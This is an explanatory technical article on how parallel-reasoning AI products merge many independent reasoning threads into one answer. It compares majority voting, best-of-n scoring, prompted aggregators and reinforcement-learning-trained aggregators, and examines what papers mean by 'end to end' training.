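# How parallel-reasoning AI products merge their answers, and whether the merging is trained end to end

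## How parallel reasoning works and what end-to-end training would mean

In parallel reasoning, a language model attempts the same question many times independently, and a further step turns the attempts into a single answer. AI companies offer it as a setting with a name such as "heavy", "pro" or "deep think". Users wait longer than usual for the reply.

The merging step might be a hand-coded rule, a language model following written instructions, or a model trained for the job with reinforcement learning. The model that generates the attempts might also have been trained with reinforcement learning to produce attempts that are useful to merge. Developers and researchers call several quite different arrangements of this kind "end to end".

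### One question, several threads

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes the example question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77. This problem doesn't require a heavy mode, but it is easy to check by eye and can stand in for an olympiad problem.

The system copies the question to *n* threads, each of which is a complete attempt at the question, sampled independently. The threads usually come from the same model and prompt, but they differ because a language model picks each next token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random. Suppose there are three threads. Thread 1 lists all eight primes correctly but adds them incorrectly and gets 67. Threads 2 and 3 both leave out 19 and get 58.

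An aggregator then turns the three threads into the merged answer, the single answer that the user receives. The aggregator can be a few lines of code that count final answers, a model that scores each thread, or a language model that reads the threads and writes a reply. A language model needs the threads prepared first, because together they can overflow its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *HEAVYSKILL* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Meituan, prunes the threads, then shuffles them so that the aggregator does not favour a particular place in the prompt. It instructs the aggregator to judge the reasoning instead of following the majority, and to work out the answer afresh if every thread looks wrong. *PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from the company StepFun, keeps only the concluding part of each thread. It can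 also repeat the cycle. In its largest setting, 32 threads feed 4 more, which feed a final thread that writes the answer.

Two related designs look similar but work differently. In *ThreadWeaver* (2025), branches split off and rejoin within a single chain of reasoning. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes an "agent swarm" in which one model assigns different subtasks to sub-agents, so no sub-agent attempts the whole question.

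Several short chains need less computation than one long chain with the same total number of tokens. With standard attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, computation grows with the square of the length, so ten chains of 10,000 tokens need about a tenth of the attention computation of one chain of 100,000. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in training at ByteDance, a single step took around four hours on 256 A100 processors once responses averaged about 100,000 tokens. The context window also sets a hard limit on length, since a chain that fills it has to stop.

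Threads also run at the same time, so *Parason* (2026), which concerns branches inside a chain, counts only the longest branch of a parallel block when measuring delay. The merge still has to wait for the slowest branch, as *Second Thought* (2026) points out, which limits the time saved. There is also some evidence that separate attempts give better results. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts plus a majority vote did better on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition than attempts that each built on the previous ones, for all three models compared.

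Heavy modes still take a lot of compute. At their largest setting, Hu and colleagues use about 1.8 million tokens on a problem from the HMMT mathematics tournament, while the model they started from uses 48,000 to answer once.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning changes a model by trial and reward. The version that matters here uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer against a known solution or a test suite. For the primes question, the program extracts the final number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a coding task, it runs the submitted code on inputs with known outputs. Lambert summarises the training as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions and adjusting the model towards the correct ones.

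"Adjust towards" has an exact meaning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out the widely used method GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

(leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer *i*, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$, the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Say the model answers the primes question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the other six less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model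 learns nothing from the question.

The checker grades only the final answer. A chain that reaches 77 through two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as one without mistakes, and training reinforces both.

In its ordinary form, this method trains the model to get each chain right on its own. Nothing in the training reflects that a chain may be one of sixteen whose answers will be combined. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a study from Meta, argue that the method can even do harm, because it pushes the model towards one way of solving a problem and so leaves an aggregator with near-copies to choose from.

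### The whole system as one objective

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRAL*, a training method from Stanford, write down what it would mean to train everything for the final result. For a given question, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y_* \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)}\big[\,r(x,y_*)\,\big]\Big]$$

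Reading from the inside out:

- $x$ is the question and $y_*$ the merged answer. (Many other papers use a starred *y* for the reference solution, which is a different thing.)
- $r(x,y_*)$ is the reward, 1 if the merged answer passes the check and 0 if it fails.
- $\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_n)$ is the aggregator, written as a probability distribution over possible merged answers given the question and the threads. $\phi$ stands for its weights, the numbers that training can change.
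- $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model that writes the threads $y_1,\dots,y_n$. It has weights $\theta$ and sees only the question.
- Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws, the outer one over sets of threads and the inner one over merged answers.
- $\max_{\theta,\phi}$ is the instruction to adjust both sets of weights until that average is as high as possible. Training repeats this over many questions.

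The formula has no term for the correctness of individual threads, so a thread matters only through its effect on the aggregator's output. The formula also covers the simplest systems, such as majority voting, where the aggregator always returns the most common final answer and has no $\phi$ to adjust.

For many aggregators, the upper limit on average accuracy is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* threads is correct. If each thread solves a question with probability *p*, pass@k for that question is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that is right one time in five has a pass@8 of about 83%. An aggregator that only selects among the threads' answers cannot beat pass@k, because when every thread is wrong it has no correct answer to select. Its accuracy can also be well below pass@k. *OPE* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 256 threads per problem from a small model on the HMMT 2025 problems.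 Majority voting stopped improving after about 20 threads, while pass@k kept rising. The threads included correct answers that majority voting missed because repeated errors outnumbered them.

On the BeyondAIME mathematics benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that single GPT-5 threads were right 70.1% of the time. With 16 threads, voting reached 73.0%, and a language model that read the threads averaged 82.5%. At least one of the 16 threads was right on 91.0% of problems (pass@16).

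Pass@k is a strict ceiling only for aggregators that select an existing answer. It is less settled whether an aggregator that writes a fresh answer can exceed it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that their model could not build correct solutions out of incorrect ones. Hu and colleagues found that, as training went on, their model more often answered correctly when every input was wrong. That is weaker evidence of combining ideas than it looks, because an aggregator that ignores its inputs and solves the problem again would sometimes succeed too.

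### Five grades of training

The objective describes the most ambitious case. Real systems fall into five grades, according to what the reward updates.

| Grade | Reward that updates the threads | Reward that updates the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | None | None (the rule has nothing learned in it) |
| Prompted aggregator | None | None (a model follows instructions) |
| Aggregator-only training | None | Success of the merged answer |
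| Co-training with separate rewards | A reward of their own | A reward of its own |
| Joint training | Success of the merged answer | Success of the merged answer |

"None" in the table means no training specifically for the heavy mode. The model that generates the threads may well have already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning on single chains. So if a company says it used reinforcement learning on its reasoning model, its product could still belong anywhere in the table.

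For the three threads that ended on 67, 58 and 58, a fixed rule such as a majority vote returns 58. Thread 1 had the complete list of primes, but the vote ignores it because such rules discard the intermediate reasoning. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes this loss in general terms. Choosing a different one of the three final answers would not have helped either.

A prompted aggregator reads the threads' working. It may find that one list includes 19, redo the sum and return 77, or it may return the answer that two threads agree on. Either way, the weights don't change, so the next user has the same chance of getting a correct answer.

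With aggregator-only training, the developer runs the aggregator on these three threads several times, rewards the runs that return 77, and adjusts the aggregator's weights to make such runs more likely. The aggregator gets better at comparing lists and rechecking sums, but the model that writes the threads gets no reward for making them easier to merge.

Co-training with separate rewards adds a signal for the threads. If that signal is each thread's own correctness, all three get 0 here. Equal rewards give zero advantages, so the thread model learns nothing from this draw, even though thread 1 supplied most of the reasoning behind a merged answer of 77. In a draw where one thread reached 77 unaided, that thread would be reinforced whether or not the aggregator used its output.

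Joint training reverses this. Because the merged answer is right, all the threads behind it get credit, including the wrong ones. This makes credit assignment difficult, meaning it is hard to decide how much each thread contributed to the merged answer's success or failure. Threads 2 and 3 were also in the winning set, but they only got in the way. Hamid and colleagues address this by drawing extra threads, forming many overlapping sets, and crediting each thread with the average result of the sets that contain it. Sets with a complete list of primes should produce 77 more often than sets without one, so over many draws a thread like thread 1 gets more credit than the others.

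Joint training is "end to end" in the strict sense because a single reward, based on the system's final output, trains every part of the system.

### What "end to end" means in practice

Hamid and colleagues and the Kimi Team both use the phrase in that strict sense. The Kimi Team say they avoid "end-to-end co-optimization". They freeze the sub-agents and train only the model that directs them, because a correct final answer does not show that every sub-agent did its job and because they expect training everything together to be unstable.

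Others use "end-to-end" more loosely. The abstract of *PaCoRe* describes the model as "trained end-to-end", but this was aggregator-only training. The reinforcement learning rewarded only the step that reads earlier threads, and Hu and colleagues took those threads from a stored pool of 24 per problem that the starting model had written beforehand. Aggarwal and colleagues also use "end-to-end", in their case for co-training with separate rewards. They train both parts on threads that the current model has just produced. The threads earn a pass@k reward, which depends on whether any thread in the group is correct, and the aggregator earns a reward for its own answer.

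Zhang and colleagues are the most explicit about the gap. Under the heading "End-to-end RL", they train a model to write code, verify it and refine it over several rounds. They optimise each turn for its own immediate reward, which code earns by passing the tests and a verdict earns by being correct. At test time, they choose the final solution by counting favourable verdicts. They note that credit could pass between turns, for example by rewarding a verifier when its criticism leads to a better repair, but they leave this for future work to keep the training simple.

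These uses of "end to end" are defensible, since the training may imitate the full pipeline or the reward may come from a final answer. But in either case, the threads may not have been trained on whether the merged answer succeeded.

Developers sometimes report that one set of weights both writes the threads and merges them ($\theta = \phi$ in the formula), but this does not show that the two roles were trained together. Wang and colleagues by default use the same model in both roles with no extra training. Hu and colleagues use the same weights in every round after training only the merging step, Aggarwal and colleagues train one model on two rewards, and Hamid and colleagues train one model on a single reward. When the weights are shared, any update meant for the aggregator also changes the model that writes the threads, but in aggregator-only training no reward steers that change towards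 more useful threads. Separate weights do not rule out joint training, since the objective allows two distinct models to be trained jointly.

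## Merging answers without training: votes, scores and prompts

A developer can build a heavy mode without training anything for it, so an aggregator is worth training only if it beats the untrained methods.

### Majority voting

Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer, which need not have more than half the votes. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) calls the method self-consistency and gives the rule as

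$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of thread *i* and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when that answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The rule rests on a hypothesis: correct lines of reasoning, however different, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. The gains can be large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 40 votes raised Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In a variant that *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) studies, the model's own confidence in each thread sets the weight of its vote.

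The hypothesis is true of some questions and false of others. Suppose each thread is right with probability 0.3. If the wrong answers scatter, so that none of them comes up nearly as often, a large vote finds the right answer even though most threads are wrong. Now suppose that one tempting wrong answer has probability 0.4 and the remaining 0.3 scatters over many others. With *n* threads, the tempting answer leads by 0.1*n* votes on average, while random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of *n*. So a bigger vote makes the wrong result more certain. With ties broken at random, the approximate figures are:

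| Threads | Vote returns the right answer | At least one thread is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 37% | 94% |
| 30 | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 11% | over 99.9% |

The 94% is pass@8, or $1 - 0.7^8$. As votes are added, accuracy rises a little at first because voting filters out the scattered answers, and then it falls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of votes, but that can hold only for questions on which the right answer is the most common one. Over a whole benchmark, voting accuracy levels off at the share of such questions as threads are added.

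To close the gap between 37% and 94%, an aggregator has to return the right answer when, on average, 2.4 of the eight threads have it and 3.2 agree on the same wrong one. A vote would favor the wrong answer, so the aggregator needs other evidence, such as a flaw in the larger group's reasoning or a condition in the question that the popular answer violates.

### Answers that cannot be counted

Voting also requires answers that a program can match. Two correct programs will usually differ in structure and variable names, and two correct proofs may have almost no lines in common. Each thread's answer then gets one vote, and none wins. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026), which describes a Google Cloud system that merges the work of four differently built agents, calls exact-match voting ill-defined for long professional answers. Its results on hard finance questions support this, since majority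 voting over eight attempts scored below a single attempt for all three Gemini models tested.

Voting can also fail when answers match only partly. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes an agent that votes on its next action at each step of a web task. On the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, its success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate action per step to 15.1% with 20, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

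For the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, one of the agents in *PoTRE* runs each candidate program on the puzzle's worked examples, discards those that fail and takes a vote among the rest. A proof written in ordinary prose can't be run this way. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) explains that Universal Self-Consistency replaces the vote count with a language model's judgement of which free-form answer is most consistent with the others.

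### Best-of-n with a scoring model

In best-of-*n* selection, a scoring model (often called a reward model) reads the question with each of the *n* threads separately and gives each thread a score. The system returns the thread with the highest score. The scoring model is trained separately to judge solutions in general, but it isn't trained on this system's merged answers. ByteDance's system similarly ranks solutions by how many favourable verdicts they receive from repeated checks.

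Best-of-n doesn't require answers to match, so it works for code and proofs, and it can pick a right answer that only one thread found. But it depends on the scorer's accuracy, and each added thread is another chance for the scorer to mistakenly give a wrong answer the top score.

*The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study, compared the untrained methods on the same sets of eight threads. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, generated the threads in its thinking mode, and two versions of AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, scored them. Each of the four competitions has 30 problems, and the researchers averaged the results over 16 sets of threads per problem. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

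| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single thread | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Best-of-8, 7B scorer | 59.4 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 22.5 |
| Best-of-8, 72B scorer | 56.6 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Prompted aggregator | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| At least one of 8 right | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

Best-of-n mostly did worse than plain voting, and a scorer ten times larger was no better overall. On HMMT 2025, selecting by score did slightly worse than a single thread, and weighting votes by score lowered accuracy to about 18%. But when the same small model answered without its thinking mode, the larger scorer beat voting on AIME 2024, 26.3% to 18.1%. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for the view that scorers help more when the threads are weak. These results cover only one family of scorers, and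 a better one could do better.

A strong general model isn't always a reliable judge either. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents could pick out their own successful attempts, and found that they couldn't do so reliably. GPT-5 sometimes rejected a correct attempt even when it had only one to judge.

### A model that reads the threads and writes an answer

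Zhao and colleagues warned their untrained aggregator in its prompt that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct, and asked it to fix mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas.

In the comparison above, the prompted aggregator did better than voting on both HMMT sets and worse on both AIME sets. It also improved less than voting did as the number of threads rose. However, it wrote relatively few tokens, about 2,800 per merge on AIME 2024 compared with about 10,200 for each thread.

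*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a trade-off in how much the aggregator reads on long research tasks. If it reads only the final answers, it loses all the evidence behind them. Summaries of the threads keep some of that evidence, but they permanently lose detail and require an extra model call per thread. Recursive self-aggregation also limits the reading, by merging a few answers at a time over several rounds. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for example, uses groups of three from a pool of 12.

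### HeavySkill

The widest test of prompted aggregation is *HEAVYSKILL*, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. The first stage of their pipeline, "parallel reasoning", samples 8 or 16 threads. In the second, "sequential deliberation", a model summarises the threads, compares the points where they differ and then answers. *HEAVYSKILL* reports the average accuracy of four sampled merged answers per question.

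They also rewrote the procedure as a "skill", a plain-text file of instructions that a coding agent such as Claude Code can load and follow. In it, they recommend three to five attempts and instruct the agent not to use the procedure for simple factual questions or casual conversation.

The tests covered 13 models, from a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On mathematics and science questions, the merged answer beat the average single thread for every model. Its advantage over voting was less clear than the paper suggests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the merged answer never scored below the vote. The largest gain was about 7 points, for Kimi K2 Thinking with 16 threads, which scored 80.3% by voting and 87.5% by merging. Results on HMMT 2025 were less consistent. Among the 12 models with a reported vote, merging 8 threads beat voting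 for five, tied for three and lost for four, while merging 16 threads beat voting for ten.

Part of that improvement comes from voting getting worse. Qwen3-32B's voting score fell from 73.3% with 8 threads to 60.0% with 16, while its merged score barely moved, from 60.8% to 62.5%. The competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so swings like this are weak evidence about either method. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, did better with voting than with merging in every reported comparison on the main mathematics benchmarks. When its threads could run Python code, merging did better, scoring 90.0% on AIME 2025 against 83.3% for voting.

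The method did little for code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the five models' scores changed by between −0.5 and +2.5 points. GPT-OSS-20B solved 69.7% of problems with a single thread and 69.2% after merging, although at least one thread was right on 89.0%. (The paper's text gives 85.5% as the merged score, but in its results table that is the share of problems on which at least one of four merged answers was right.) On Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended chat, all five models did slightly worse after merging.

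Wang and colleagues also argue that the aggregator can find answers that no thread contained. They report that in "nearly half" of their trials, the four merged answers included a correct one more often than the threads did. The main results table shows this once, for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT with 8 threads, by a margin of one problem. Two further cases appear on a set of olympiad questions. This comparison gives the aggregator four tries, but a user gets only one merged answer. In the reported results, the average accuracy of the merged answers never exceeded pass@k, the share of problems that at least one thread solved.

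Several smaller experiments help to explain what the second stage does:

- **Who merges.** Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves only 12.8% of AIME 2025 problems by itself. As an aggregator for threads from a different model, it still improved on their average accuracy. Merging seems to depend more on careful reading than on the ability to solve the problem.
- **Which threads to show.** Given 256 threads to choose from, the best policy was to show the aggregator those that shared the most common answer. Choosing for diversity did no better than choosing at random, and choosing the longest threads did worst.
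- **Repeating the merge.** Over four rounds, average accuracy rose but the chance that at least one merged answer was right fell. The researchers suspect that errors from earlier rounds carry over.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment. They took saved threads from a 7-billion-parameter model, kept questions on which at most 62.5% of the threads were right, and rewarded the model for correct merged answers. Accuracy after merging rose by about 10% within the first 100 training steps. Training stayed stable with 8 threads in the prompt, but with 16 the model's outputs lost their variety after 100 steps, which the researchers attribute to the limited length of text the model can handle. Because the threads were saved ones, the reward applied only to the merging, which makes this what the report calls aggregator-only training, although the researchers present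 it as improving both the threads and the merging.

### Following a wrong majority

An aggregator that reads the threads is useful mainly when the majority answer is wrong but a minority of threads have the right one, because voting always gets those questions wrong. The measured share of these questions that aggregators answer correctly varies widely.

Kankariya and Arık took questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and isolated the cases where only a minority of the answers were correct. Their untrained synthesiser returned the correct answer in 41% of these cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33% with Gemini 3 Flash, 30% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 22% with DeepSeek V3.2. They report this as a net gain of a little over 2 points of accuracy. But they calculated the gain by dividing the number of these successes by the number of questions, which leaves out any correct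 majorities that the synthesiser overturned.

When all four agents disagreed, Gemini 3 Flash, the synthesiser, did no better than picking an answer at random. It was right on 5.8% of those questions, while at least one agent was right on 20.7%. The synthesiser apparently needs some agreement among the candidates. The four agents use different strategies, so recovery rates could be lower for threads sampled from a single prompt, which are more likely to share mistakes.

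*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the gains and losses from replacing a majority vote with an untrained judge, using small, older models. When the majority was wrong, the judge recovered the right answer in 6.7% of cases on GSM8K and 72.7% on AMC, a mathematics competition. But it also got about 10% of the GSM8K cases and 17% of the AMC cases wrong when the majority was right. Over four benchmarks the gains and losses roughly cancelled, leaving average accuracy within about a point of the majority vote's.

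Wang and colleagues found a better balance between corrections and new errors when they ran their 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions with 16 threads each. When fewer than half the threads were right, merging corrected the answer to over 500 questions and failed to correct about 1,400. When most threads were right, merging produced a wrong answer to only about 30 questions.

An agent's assigned role can mislead a synthesiser, as can the number of agents that agree. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examined systems in which models play medical specialists. In 5% of the audited cases, a correct minority view appeared but lost to the majority. In 29%, the systems relied on a speaker's role instead of checking the evidence. In one example, the synthesiser adopted the reading of a pelvic scan from the agent labelled "Radiology" although two other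 specialists held to a different answer. Threads in a heavy mode normally have no such labels, which removes this particular source of error.

### Sensitivity to order

The order of the threads affects the merged answer, although it shouldn't. The most direct measurement is in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which gave a summarising model the responses of five different models. Putting the strongest model's response last instead of first raised accuracy from 50.0% to 52.4% on a set of competition problems. Across the paper's three benchmarks, the gain ranged from zero to 3 points.

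The effects are far larger in long lists, where the bias tends to reverse. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked 15 models which of two labels was more common among 2,000 short items, split 1,100 to 900. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orderings, and models generally did best when the majority items came first. In nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers examined, the visible reasoning mostly listed items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) likewise found that models' choices shift towards earlier candidates as the list grows.

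Neither task is the same as reading 16 attempts at one problem, so we shouldn't expect a 40-point effect in a heavy mode. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found almost no bias in the stronger models when there were only two options. GPT-4o chose the first option 49.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results suggest that the effect is small for a capable model with a handful of threads and grows as the prompt fills up. Shuffling, which Wang and colleagues use, stops the bias from consistently favouring one thread, but a particular user's answer can still depend on the shuffle.

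### The case for hand design

Despite these weaknesses, leaving the merging untrained has practical advantages. The developer needs no training run, no stock of questions with known answers and no access to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues could apply one pipeline to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, whose weights only their developers can change. When a better model comes out, the developer can put it straight into the existing system. Kankariya and Arık's four-agent design scored 44.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with Gemini 3 Pro and 49.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

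Hand-designed merging is also easier to inspect and change. If a vote picks the wrong answer, the counts show how that answer won. A prompt is less transparent because the model's response to it is hard to predict, but anyone can read the instructions and change them in minutes. A trained aggregator's behavior is encoded in its weights, so changing it requires more training.

However, rewriting the instructions has had limited effect. Kankariya and Arık tried three different prompts on 170 questions where a wrong answer had outvoted the right one. The prompts recovered the right answer on 25% to 34% of the questions, and the one that asked for step-by-step reasoning did best. Chen and colleagues tried telling models to process every item, suggesting that they count in groups, and having them write their own instructions. None of the three consistently improved accuracy, and large differences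 between orderings remained.

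## Training only the model that merges the answers

When better instructions stop helping, a developer can train the aggregator and leave the model that writes the threads unchanged. Four research groups published versions of this approach between June 2025 and January 2026.

### The recipe

1. A fixed model writes many threads for each training question, and the developer stores them.
2. A program puts several threads for one question into a prompt, along with the question and an instruction to produce a single answer.
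3. The aggregator responds to that same prompt several times, often eight.
4. A program gives each merged answer a verifiable reward.
5. The update reinforces the better merged answers and changes only the aggregator's weights.

In the notation of the full objective, this is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y_* \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)}\big[\,r(x,y_*)\,\big]\Big]$$

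where $\theta_0$ stands for frozen weights. The reward is the same as in joint training, but $\theta$ no longer appears under the "max". For the purposes of the update, the threads are just more text in the prompt, like the question.

Because only the merging model is trained, the developer can save compute by reusing stored threads in new combinations, and doesn't need access to the weights of the model that generated them. Zhao and colleagues drew 128 threads per question and divided them into 16 sets of eight, but two sets per question worked almost as well.

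### Gains over voting and prompting

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model called the Sample Set Aggregator to read threads from a larger one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model generated five threads for each question in two mathematics collections, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Dropping questions whose threads were too long or mostly invalid left about 17,400 prompts. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the required format and 0 for anything else.

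They then compared methods on five mathematics test sets, with five threads per question. The figures are average percentages correct.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single thread | 45.5 |
| Prompted aggregator, 3B | 28.7 |
| Prompted aggregator, 7B | 43.8 |
| Majority vote | 49.7 |
| Best-of-5, 7B scorer | 53.0 |
| Trained aggregator, 0.5B | 54.7 |
| Trained aggregator, 3B | 56.1 |
| At least one of 5 right | 59.7 |

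Small models of this generation merged answers poorly without training, and even the 7B model did worse than a single thread. After training, a 0.5B model beat a scorer 14 times its size.

The size of the gain is less certain. Two of the five test sets have only 30 and 40 questions but count as much as the others in the average. With all 2,563 questions pooled, the advantage over voting was still statistically significant. The scoring is also inconsistent, since pass@5 on MATH is 78.0% in the main results, but in the error analysis 83.4% of questions have the right answer among the threads. If the main scoring missed some correct threads because of their format, it may have made voting look weaker than it was.

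Zhao and colleagues trained an aggregator, AggLM, starting from the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B. An identical copy of that model wrote the threads. They built 446,220 training prompts from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. On the same eight-thread sets used to compare the untrained methods, AggLM scored 70.7% on AIME 2024, 50.0% on AIME 2025, 33.3% on HMMT 2024 and 32.1% on HMMT 2025. These scores are 3 to 5 points higher than voting and 4 to 7 points higher than the same model prompted to merge answers without this training.

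AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when even the most common answer had few votes, and the two methods did about equally well when most threads agreed.

AggLM's practice on 40,000 more problems explains little of its advantage. When the researchers trained the thread-writing model on the same problems, its single-thread accuracy changed by between −1 and +5 points and stayed far below AggLM's. They also trained one model to both write threads and merge answers. Its merging accuracy was within 2 points of the dedicated aggregator's on every competition, so a developer could ship one set of weights for both jobs.

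### Mixing easy and hard examples

Zhao and colleagues call a training prompt hard if the most common answer among its threads is wrong, and easy if that answer is right. The mix of hard and easy prompts strongly affected what the aggregator learned.

If the developer uses only hard prompts because voting gets those wrong, the aggregator never receives a reward for agreeing with the most common answer. It can learn to discount agreement among the threads, and it will then get many questions wrong that a simple vote would have got right. Hard prompts also produce few rewards, because often none of the threads is right and all eight merged answers fail.

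Training the aggregator only on easy prompts teaches it to repeat the most common answer, because doing so always earns the full reward. Checking the reasoning behind the answers earns nothing extra, so the aggregator ends up doing what a simple vote count could do with less compute.

The researchers kept all the hard prompts and varied the number of easy ones. Averaged over the four competitions, the results were:

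| Easy prompts per 100 hard ones | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.5 |
| 0 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 46.5 |
| 270 (no filtering) | 43.0 |

Training on hard prompts alone barely helped, and it left the aggregator slightly worse than before on HMMT 2024. Training on the unfiltered mixture was little better than voting, which averages 42.4%. No run used easy prompts alone, so the evidence for the second habit is less direct.

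Surprisingly, five easy prompts per 100 hard ones recover most of the gain. Rejecting the majority answer would still look like a good strategy in that mixture, so distrust of the majority can't be the full explanation. Perhaps many hard prompts never produce a correct merged answer and so contribute no update, which would give the easy prompts influence out of proportion to their number. The study doesn't test this.

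Hu and colleagues instead filtered the training data for PaCoRe by the share of correct threads. For mathematics, they kept problems on which at least one but fewer than nine of the 24 stored threads were right. For code, the upper limit was 15. This removes the easiest problems, but the correct answer may still be the most common one, because the wrong answers may differ from one another. Partway through training, they filtered again and kept only prompts that the current aggregator got right some of the time.

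### Merging over several rounds

An aggregator can also merge its own merged answers. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) begins with a version that needs no training. A model writes 16 threads. It then receives four of them at random and writes an improved solution. It does this 16 times with different random choices, and the 16 new solutions replace the old pool. After ten rounds, the system picks one solution at random as the merged answer. No prompt contains more than four solutions, but a good idea from any original thread can spread through the whole pool.

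With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, the loop raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 43.9% for a single thread to 56.5% after one round and 73.2% after ten. A majority vote with the same number of model calls reached 68.3%. On HMMT 2025, the loop scored 47.6%, compared with 35.0% for the vote. Voting scored slightly higher on SuperGPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on which threads can easily agree.

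On the mathematics sets, the chance that the pool contained at least one correct answer stayed roughly level over the rounds, while average accuracy rose towards that level. On code, that chance fell by 6 to 8%. So the loop seems mostly to spread correct answers already in the pool, and it sometimes loses one.

Venkatraman and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model in the ordinary way, rewarding it for solving problems on its own. The training set had 16,000 mathematics problems and about 12,000 puzzles. In the loop, this copy did worse than the original model on four of five groups of tasks. They attribute this to a mismatch between the bare questions the model trained on and the loop's prompts, which are full of other solutions.

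The remedy, called aggregation-aware training, adds prompts that contain a question and four threads from the original model. Training still rewards a correct answer. A copy trained on this mixture beat the ordinarily trained copy on all five groups of tasks and beat the original model on all except AIME 2025. It also improved on programming problems, although the training set had none. For developers, the first result means that training that improves a model's single answers can make its heavy mode worse.

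Aggregation-aware training doesn't fit neatly into one grade. On merge prompts, it trains only the aggregator, because the threads come from a frozen model. But it also trains the same weights on bare questions, which rewards the threads for their own correctness. Aggarwal and colleagues overlook this second part when they list the method as one that doesn't update the threads. Each merge is rewarded only for its own answer, so no credit passes back through the ten rounds. Venkatraman and colleagues leave training across rounds to future work.

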